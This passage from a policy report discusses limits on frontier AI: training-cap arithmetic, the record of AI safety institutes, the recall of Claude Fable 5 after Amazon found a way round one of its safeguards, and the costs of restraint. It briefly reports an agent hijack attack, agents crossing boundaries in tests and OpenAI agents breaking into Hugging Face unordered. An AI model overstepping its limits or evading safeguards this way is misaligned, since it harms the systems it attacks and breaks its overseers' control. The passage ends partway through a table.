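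### Cheaper to use is not cheaper to train

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of using AI models to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure excludes the cost of training the models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

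Other estimates are lower, and the rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year. Prices also reflect profits and subsidies, so they do not track computing needs exactly.

The cost of using AI at a given level of capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of using a dangerous new ability would therefore fall fastest while governments were still deciding how to respond. At the average rate, an attack that needed $10,000 of AI use today would need about $60 in two years.

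*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too, which makes open models less of a threat to their business. Cheap use therefore does not mean that followers are gaining on the leaders. But who sells the ability most cheaply hardly matters for arms control. Once someone has published a dangerous model, price will not stop many people from getting it for long, so a regime has to act before publication.

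### How long a training cap would last

For a cap on training, the rate that matters is the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If that need falls by a factor *r* each year, a fixed cap holds back a fixed capability for this long:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log *r*

Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10²⁸ operations today. The table shows how many years would pass before someone could reach it without exceeding the caps from published proposals.

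| Cap on a training run | Need halves each year | Need falls threefold | Need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI) | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 |

The rate matters nearly as much as the cap. At the threefold rate, a cap set a hundred times below today's need fails after more than four years. Mistakenly using Epoch AI's 13-fold figure would give an estimate of under two years.

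The same effect applies on a smaller scale to DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025. Training it took about four times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. At the threefold rate, a developer could have matched it within the limit about 15 months later, in the spring of 2026. MIRI's team worries about much more capable systems than R1, but developers would eventually be able to train those within the limit too.

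Cheating gets easier even faster than legal progress is made, because a hidden site that is far too small today may soon be large enough. Ten thousand hidden H100s would take 79 years to complete a training run of 10²⁸ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could reach the same capability in just under three years if they started three years from now, and in four months if they started five years from now.

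Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement. They cite an estimate that at most about 1,300 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. As advanced AI needs smaller sites, inspectors have many more places to search.

Governments could lower the cap as training became more efficient, but each cut would restrict more ordinary research.

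They could also try to slow the improvement. Developers achieved the threefold rate while they were free to experiment, and it might drop if a regime restricted large experiments or banned some research, as MIRI's would. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such bans would help. New ways of training across scattered, ordinary hardware would have the opposite effect.

### Hopeless or urgent

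Some people think AI spreads too fast to control. Methods leak, nobody can recall published weights, and the compute required falls every year, so they expect a regime to restrain honest developers for a while and then fail. They want governments to spend the time and money on defences instead. Few writers reject controls entirely. Strange Loop Canon doubts that breakthroughs can stay secret but still calls chip embargoes "probably good".

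Others conclude that if control does not come soon, it will have to cover more actors. Almost all the relevant chips now pass through a few factories, and the closest followers are companies in two countries. In ten years, the same rule might have to cover universities and criminal groups in a hundred countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that how long current enforcement would work depends on how fast compute needs fall, but they do not say when governments must act.

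The two camps disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. Fast spread makes a permanent ban on a fixed capability nearly unworkable, unless the cap keeps falling and the inspectors keep up. It does much less damage to a plan that needs only a delay, which can sometimes be short. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods they used to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and plan to move their own systems to safer standards by the middle of 2027. If open-weight models trail by three to seven months, one of them might find the same weaknesses between March and July 2027, or later if the companies' unreleased models are further ahead. The delay helps because a fix already exists and people need time to install it. It would help far less against a danger that nobody knew how to defend against.

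The view that control is hopeless would be stronger if Chinese companies kept pace after losing access to both American chips and the outputs of American models, because there would be no obvious way left to slow them. It would also be stronger if the compute needed for a given ability began to fall tenfold a year, or if small groups in many countries started to train models close to the frontier.

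The case for acting soon would be stronger if the gap between the leading AI developers and their closest followers stayed at a few months, and those followers remained few and dependent on the same chip factories. Governments would then have only a small number of developers to bind and could enforce an agreement through the chip supply, but they would have little time to do so. If the gap grew to several years, a narrow agreement would last longer, and governments could wait for better evidence before signing one.

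Abilities that open-weight models already have can't be kept from spreading. But as of December 2026, the evidence favors the view that the spread of future frontier models can be prevented, since training them still takes hardware that few can get.

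## The record of national AI safety institutes

Even a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing would need experts that both governments trust to assess what a model can do. The closest existing bodies are the AI safety institutes, government organisations that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain opened the world's first in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* lists laying the foundations for "technically grounded international governance" as one of the institute's aims.

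### The institutes and their powers

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute is part of the science ministry and, by its own figures, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

The American institute, founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the first change, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), after which the Commerce Department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts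 its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings the total to about a sixth of the British figure.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a coalition of universities and research institutes that represents China abroad more than it tests models. Separate regulators approve public chatbots, so the Chinese experts whom foreign institutes usually meet cannot stop a release.

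In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, founded an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among them. A year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title.

| Body | Money | Staff | Power to demand a model |
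|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of the British total | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Members' own | Members' own | None |
| International network | Members' own | Members' own | None |

The European Commission, which represents the EU in the network, is an exception. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse, but those powers took effect only in August 2026.

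### What the tests have found

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In late 2024, British and American testers jointly examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later called such access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

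Some of this work has made products safer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found an attack that hijacked ChatGPT's agent about half the time, and that the company fixed the flaw within one business day. British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The American contribution has since become harder to see. Transformer found that the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

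A company would rather hear about a flaw from a tester than from an attacker, so it has good reason to welcome such findings, but less reason to wait for them when a competitor is about to release something. Google told Time in 2025 that it had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. The institute had no power to require earlier access.

Testers do not need a developer's permission when a model's weights are public. The American centre has published two evaluations of models from China's DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, and reported serious security weaknesses. This is the closest any institute has come to testing an unwilling developer's model, but a state with a secret model would not publish the weights. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the centre for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".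 A Chinese official could reasonably discount the centre's findings because American politicians value it for this purpose.

### How far joint tests agree

Officials in two countries might trust a result that both countries had produced. The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so nobody had to negotiate access. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Later rounds covered safeguards in other languages and how agents handled fraud, data leaks and hacking tasks.

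The participants learned more about measurement than about danger. Their scores depended on settings such as how many attempts an agent was allowed, and human graders sometimes disagreed with the AI models that marked the answers. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. One that allows 20 has an 88% chance:

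1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Two institutes could both be honest and competent and still tell their governments opposite things. The British institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A treaty that set limits by measured ability would have to specify the number of attempts and the computing budget for tests, or each party could choose the ones that suited it.

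The exercises show that institutes can run the same tests and find out why their results differ. The institutes have not yet had to agree on whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

In June 2026, the US government forced a leading model off the market, and its own testing centre had little to do with the decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. The company says the US government and the British institute were among those that had tested Fable's safeguards beforehand. Amazon researchers then found a way round one of these safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. The next afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both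 models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. People often describe this as a hold on the release, but it was a recall three days after release.

Transformer calls the centre "only peripherally involved". It seems to have tested the model days before the order, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

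The centre had a clearer role in what followed. Anthropic trained a new filter to block Amazon's method, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only public source for this, because the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month.

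Anthropic also says that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon. If so, a few days of technical review might have prevented more than two weeks of disruption. The government may have known of something worse, but its order gave Anthropic no details. Without a published assessment from the centre, outsiders cannot tell whether the recall was justified.

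### Politics and goodwill

The American centre's superiors in government also caused its other troubles in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, this was partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned within months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that the ban on publishing would last while officials implemented a new executive order. In November, the centre was still not publishing and had only an acting director.

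That order, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the job of designing classified tests of AI's hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Brennan Center notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff under this administration. The order asks but does not require developers to give 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

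Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack would also help attackers. But other countries cannot repeat a test without knowing how it was done. The NSA's director now decides when to share results, even with American researchers.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could now soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope the move will bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust the centre would care more about whether its findings had been softened.

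Britain's institute has coped better with politics. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, but renamed it and told it not to work on bias or free speech. It still depends on companies' goodwill. In its story on the institute's first year, MLex expected statutory powers to follow. In October 2025, a minister, asked about binding powers, said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By August 2026, after agents had crossed boundaries during security tests, Narayan would not rule out legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

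British experts disagree about whether the institute should have such powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making the testers regulators would threaten their standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could satisfy both by giving the powers to a separate regulator and leaving the tests to the existing testing institute.

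### Assessments that include China

Two other bodies assess AI for many governments without testing models themselves. One is the group of independent experts who write the International AI Safety Report under Bengio, with a secretariat inside the British institute. The other is the UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. It reports every year to the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

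Bengio's team started earlier and can concentrate on the dangers of general-purpose AI, but it relies on one host government. The panel has a mandate from nearly the whole world, but it has to cover far more, including AI's effects on development. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two bodies does not amount to two independent opinions.

Chinese experts take part in both, although China stayed outside the testing network. One reason may be that no government has to open its laboratories for a shared review. Such a review relies mainly on published evidence, so it has less to draw on whenever an institute stops publishing. Neither body is backed by a treaty like the one that made the ozone panels effective, which obliges governments to meet and consider changing the limits after each review.

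### Willing companies and unwilling states

People who favour an international regime can point out that in early 2023 no government had a dedicated team for testing frontier models. Within three years, competing companies were letting officials run test attacks on their unreleased products, and testers from several countries had run the same experiments. Hiring those testers and developing their methods takes time, and a treaty body could take over much of that work.

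Sceptics can point out that, over the same three years, companies chose what to share. The American government stopped its experts from publishing, then largely bypassed them in its first serious decision about a released model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by testers they select. That overlooks the government institutes, but it is nearly true of the evaluations the American public can now read.

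Good evidence supports both the optimists' view that governments can become competent at testing and the sceptics' view that this competence brings little authority. An international body would need competence and authority.

The record is even weaker evidence about inspecting a state that wants to cheat. A company gains from having flaws found in the model it intends to sell, whereas a cheating state would hand over a harmless model and hide the dangerous one, which no test of the harmless model would reveal. Suppose companies were 95% likely to cooperate with testers if inspections of unwilling states would work, and 90% likely if they would not. Seeing companies cooperate should then raise a reader's confidence in such inspections only from 30% to 31%. The same limit applies to OpenMined's demonstration with Anthropic and the British institute.

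The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows what a technical body with legal powers can do. It enforces a treaty with 193 member states, and its inspectors have the right to enter the sites those states declare. It has about 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year, not much more than the British AI institute does. By 2023, it had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons its members had declared.

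Chemical weapons inspectors make their results credible to governments that distrust each other by sending samples to at least two approved laboratories, usually in different countries. To stay approved, a laboratory must keep passing tests in which it identifies chemicals that the organisers already know. AI institutes could copy this now, without a treaty. An organiser could plant faults in a set of models, send the same set to institutes in London, Washington, Singapore and Shanghai, and publish how many faults each one found.

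Syria showed the limits of these powers. It joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration and warned for years that it was incomplete, and investigators later blamed Syria's air force for further chemical attacks. The OPCW began to learn how much it had missed only after the government fell in December 2024, and it then suspected more than 100 sites, far more than Syria had declared. The inspectors had removed most of a dangerous stockpile, but they could not force the government to make a full declaration.

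AI inspectors could also watch an operator delete a model without knowing whether someone had kept a copy. Chemical weapons inspectors don't have this difficulty, because they can watch a tonne of nerve agent burn and know that it is gone.

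## What AI has delivered so far and what restraint would cost

Testing institutes cost little compared with what people might give up under a cap on frontier AI. If stronger models would bring new medicines and faster growth, delaying them does harm, and a government needs stronger evidence of danger to justify the delay. A limit is worth having when:

fall in the chance of disaster × harm the disaster would do > benefits forgone

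If the benefits forgone double, the limit has to reduce the risk by twice as much.

A cap on new frontier models would leave today's models running, and even MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using them. An estimate of the benefits forgone should therefore count only the gains that need stronger models, not everything AI has delivered.

### Investment and growth

The clearest economic effect so far comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much this construction has raised American GDP. He counted spending on data centres and their equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Assuming that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output, he found that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.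 Including the boom in AI shares, which makes their owners more willing to spend, raised the effect to about 0.6%.

These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any work AI has done. Furman excluded productivity gains because he finds the signs of them "debatable and not large".

His model also gives a rough short-run cost for an abrupt halt. If the construction boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, well short of a recession. Some of the money would go to other uses. Private investment outside computing has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that demand from data centres had raised prices enough to add to overall inflation.

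Companies plan to build many more data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $10.3 trillion of American investment over 2025–2032, about 3.6% of GDP a year. Companies would still need some of those data centres to run existing models under a cap. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) points out that the biggest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match such spending. The firms must therefore expect large gains, though they could be wrong.

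Economists disagree about how much AI has raised productivity so far. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the effect is small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that gains from earlier investment are now arriving. Both views fit the "J-curve" that Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, describes. Companies first spend time and money reorganising, so measured productivity can stall before it climbs. Small early gains are therefore likely whether AI turns out to be modest or transformative, so they are weak evidence for either.

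### Use, time saved and profits

A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Older figures are not comparable because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, while it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms using AI also understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by firm size.

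Employees mostly use AI lightly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026 and 32% used it at least a few times a week. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national tracker that found workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours.

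That last figure allows a rough estimate of what existing models are worth. Furman's numbers imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion. If labour accounts for 60% of the value of output, and workers use the time they save as productively as the rest of their working time, output rises by about 1.3%, or $450 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because people are estimating their own savings and may not spend the saved time working. The savings are also uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

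Company profits have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 37% of respondents attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6% credited it with a significant effect and at least 5% of profit. Yet 80% said it had made them personally more productive. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), who were reporting on their own employers.

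The gap between personal and company gains has at least two explanations. Workers may save time on small tasks without changing how the company runs. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration. Or competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers, in which case the public would benefit even though profits stayed flat.

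### Proofs, a medicine and driverless cars

AI's most impressive gains of 2026 are in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

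He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Mathematicians can now rely on the many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but they have learned much less about why it is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof passed 250,000 pages. This difficulty may be temporary, since human experts have managed to unpack an AI proof of a weaker statement (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

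In medicine, the most advanced example is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine, which developed the drug with AI, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Insilico used specialised drug-design software and was already testing the drug in people before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the project did not depend on today's frontier models.

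Driverless cars have already produced a measurable benefit. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over so many miles, luck is an unlikely explanation. The main doubt is whether the human drivers were comparable, since Waymo made the comparison itself. The figure also doesn't cover every kind of failure. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

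### Which gains a cap would stop

| Gain | Did it need frontier models? | Would it continue under a cap on new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Mostly | In part |
| Time saved at work | Yes, when those models were new | Yes, and it could grow |
| Mathematical proofs | Yes | Today's models could find more, but perhaps not the hardest |
| Rentosertib | No | Yes |
| Fewer injury crashes | No, it relies on specialised driving software | Yes, if the cap exempts such software |

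The last condition matters because MIRI's draft would forbid any training run above its limit, whatever the model is for, so a company could not use a larger run to improve a driving system. An exemption would preserve more of the benefit, but inspectors would then have to check that a model declared for driving was actually built for driving.

Most current gains would remain under a cap, and time savings could grow as existing models became cheaper and more companies learned to use them. But a cap imposed in January 2026 might have prevented the autumn's proofs. Nobody could have listed them beforehand as a loss, so a tally of gains so far probably understates what people would give up under a cap.

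### What one year's delay would cost

Suppose stronger models would raise American growth by *g* a year for ten years, after which output stayed at the higher level. Delaying the whole process by a year costs, in total:

GDP × [(1 + *g*)¹⁰ − 1]

This equals one year of the full eventual gain, because every benefit arrives a year late. The calculation leaves out ordinary growth and values future dollars the same as present ones.

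ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, reports that productivity grew by 2.3% a year until 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. The middle scenario below assumes this gap closes, which would add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The figures for the slow and fast scenarios are invented.

The table then gives the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster that would justify the delay, for each of two disasters. The first halves American output for ten years, a loss of $170 trillion. The second kills all 340 million Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion at $10 million a life, which is close to the values American regulators use.

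| Scenario | Added growth | Cost of one year's delay | Fall needed if the disaster halves output | Fall needed if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 points | $0.7 trillion | 0.4 points | 0.02 points |
| Middle | 0.7 points | $2.5 trillion | 1.4 points | 0.07 points |
| Fast | 5 points | $21 trillion | 13 points | 0.6 points |

A year's delay would remove only a small part of the chance of disaster, because one year may not be enough to fix the problem. If the chance is 10% and the delay removes a twentieth of it, the chance falls by 0.5 percentage points. Delay is then worthwhile in the slow scenario for either disaster. In the middle scenario it is worthwhile only to prevent the deadlier one, and in the fast scenario it is not quite worthwhile even for that.

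GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer. About three million Americans die each year. If stronger AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 150,000 more deaths, a loss worth another $1.5 trillion. Long clinical trials don't prevent this loss, because a trial that starts a year late also ends a year late. The loss would be smaller if good drug candidates were already waiting for hospitals to test them. A delay would also do less harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the speed of adoption limits AI's benefits, because companies would spend the year learning to use the models they already have.

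A longer halt costs proportionately more. A twenty-year halt would cost about $430 trillion in the fast scenario, and to justify that it would have to lower the chance of the deadlier disaster by 13 percentage points. MIRI's team wants a halt that could last decades, so it has to show a much larger reduction in risk than the AI Futures Project does for each pause of a few months. A longer halt could also reduce the risk more, if researchers used the time well.

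### How each side reads the gains

AI has had little effect on the economy so far, but this is weak evidence about both the benefits that limits would sacrifice and the dangers they would prevent. Supporters of limits can cite it to argue that restraint would sacrifice little, and opponents to argue that AI is not about to threaten anyone. However, benefits and dangers can arrive at different times. Productivity rises only after many companies reorganise, but OpenAI's agents did not need wide adoption to break into Hugging Face. Small gains so far may also be a poor guide to later ones. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

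Large gains are just as ambiguous. They mean more is lost by delaying, but a model that can do what the best mathematicians could not may also be able to do things nobody has prepared for. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The question is reasonable because the weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in cryptography were also mathematical discoveries. An opponent can reply that finding a proof is weak evidence that a model could, or would, escape human control.

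The table makes some combinations of beliefs hard to defend. Someone who says a cap would be ruinously expensive is assuming the fast scenario, and models that could add five points to growth would probably be more dangerous than today's. Delay costs about 31 times as much in the fast scenario as in the slow one, so it is equally worthwhile only if it also prevents about 31 times as much expected harm. A supporter of a cap who thinks superintelligence is near would also struggle to defend calling restraint cheap, but could still argue that the danger grows faster than the benefits. Most of the dispute depends on whether that is true.

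### Results that would move each side

The most useful experiment would measure the value of a year's progress directly. Researchers could randomly assign teams within the same companies to use either the newest models or year-old ones, then compare their work after six months. If the teams with older models did nearly as well, opponents should lower their estimate of the benefits lost to a delay, and if those teams did far worse, supporters should raise theirs. The government's withdrawal of Claude Fable in June was a small natural experiment of this kind, because Anthropic's customers lost its best public model for more than two weeks while other companies' customers kept theirs.

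Several other results would help:

- **Productivity:** Growth above 3% for several years, fastest in the industries using the newest models, would be strong evidence that delay is expensive. The same growth among companies using older models would suggest that a cap would forgo less.
- **Profits:** If McKinsey's 37% rose well above half without much improvement in the models, existing AI would have more left to give than opponents of a cap assume.
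- **Medicine:** Approval of rentosertib would show that AI can help find useful drugs, but specialised software could take the credit. A successful Phase 3 trial of a drug that only a frontier model had been able to design would count far more against a cap.
- **Danger:** Evaluators could track whether models that get better at designing medicines also get better at designing pathogens. If the two abilities came apart, developers might keep the benefit without the risk, and supporters would have less reason to restrict both. If they always rose together, opponents would have to treat each medical advance as a warning as well.

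## Indicators and forecasts for tracking the prospects of a regime

News relevant to an AI agreement comes out every week, and people on both sides can usually fit it into what they already think. They could judge it more fairly by choosing a few indicators in advance, checking them on fixed dates, and comparing the results with earlier forecasts.

### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator must be observable to outsiders by a stated date, with a judge whom both sides of the debate accept. An alert from Beijing to Washington about a runaway AI system would reveal a great deal, but it would be a poor indicator because the two governments might keep it secret. If no official figure exists, the two sides of the debate could appoint what *Long list of AI questions* calls a resolution council, a group that agrees to give a verdict.

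An indicator should also be hard to game. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined conditions for relaxing a treaty's cap on training. Companies with money at stake would try to meet such a condition even if doing so didn't serve its purpose, while people who wanted to keep the cap might try to stop anyone from meeting it, even after AI had become safe. The paper also found that conditions that are easy to check tend to be less accurate measures of the danger.

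Finally, the two sides should give the event different odds. Suppose two people agree that a disaster has a 30% chance if some event happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Anna thinks the event is 80% likely, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Their estimates of disaster are:

Anna: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%

Ben: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

Once the date has passed, they will agree, at either 30% or 2%. If they had both given the event the same odds, their estimates would on average end up as far apart as they started, however much each person learned, unless the person with the lower estimate could end up with the higher one. This is because each person's estimate today is already an average of the two estimates they might hold later, weighted by the odds of the event.

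### Four vague conditions made precise

| What people want to know | A question that could be settled | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Would rival states accept inspections? | Will American or Chinese government inspectors enter a working AI data centre in the other country, with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, by 31 December 2027? | Both governments, in published statements |
| Do scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe? | Will fewer than 10% of a fixed panel of AI researchers give at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, in a survey completed by 31 December 2028? | A polling organisation that both sides choose |
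| Can AI improve itself? | Will a company's AI research run for three months without people choosing the experiments, at four times its pace before October 2025, by 31 December 2027? | An outside evaluator with unredacted access |
| Are Washington and Beijing serious about AI incidents? | Will they publish the same text saying who staffs their incident channel and what follows an alert, by 30 June 2027? | A resolution council |

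The question about inspections needs a minimum size because a government could otherwise satisfy it by admitting inspectors to a nearly empty building. The survey needs a fixed panel because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can both change the result. The median date researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in one survey to 2047 in a later one. Researchers may have learned something between the surveys, or they may have continued an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

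Official texts can be just as ambiguous. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on their next round of talks. The White House said the talks would happen "by November 2026" and Beijing said "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. The White House also called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using its name for all AI, so a careless judge could count them as talks about superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

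A precise forecasting question can exclude events that are relevant to what it is meant to track. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American government's recall of Claude Fable 5, two days after the survey closed, did not count because Anthropic had already released the model. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene was right about their willingness but would have received no credit for the recall.

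### Ten indicators

Some interpretations in the last two columns are inferences from each side's arguments, because few people have said how they would read a particular figure.

| Indicator | State on 5 December 2026 | Source | Supporters of limits | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered | One large case, in July | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Developers can lose control | One company was careless |
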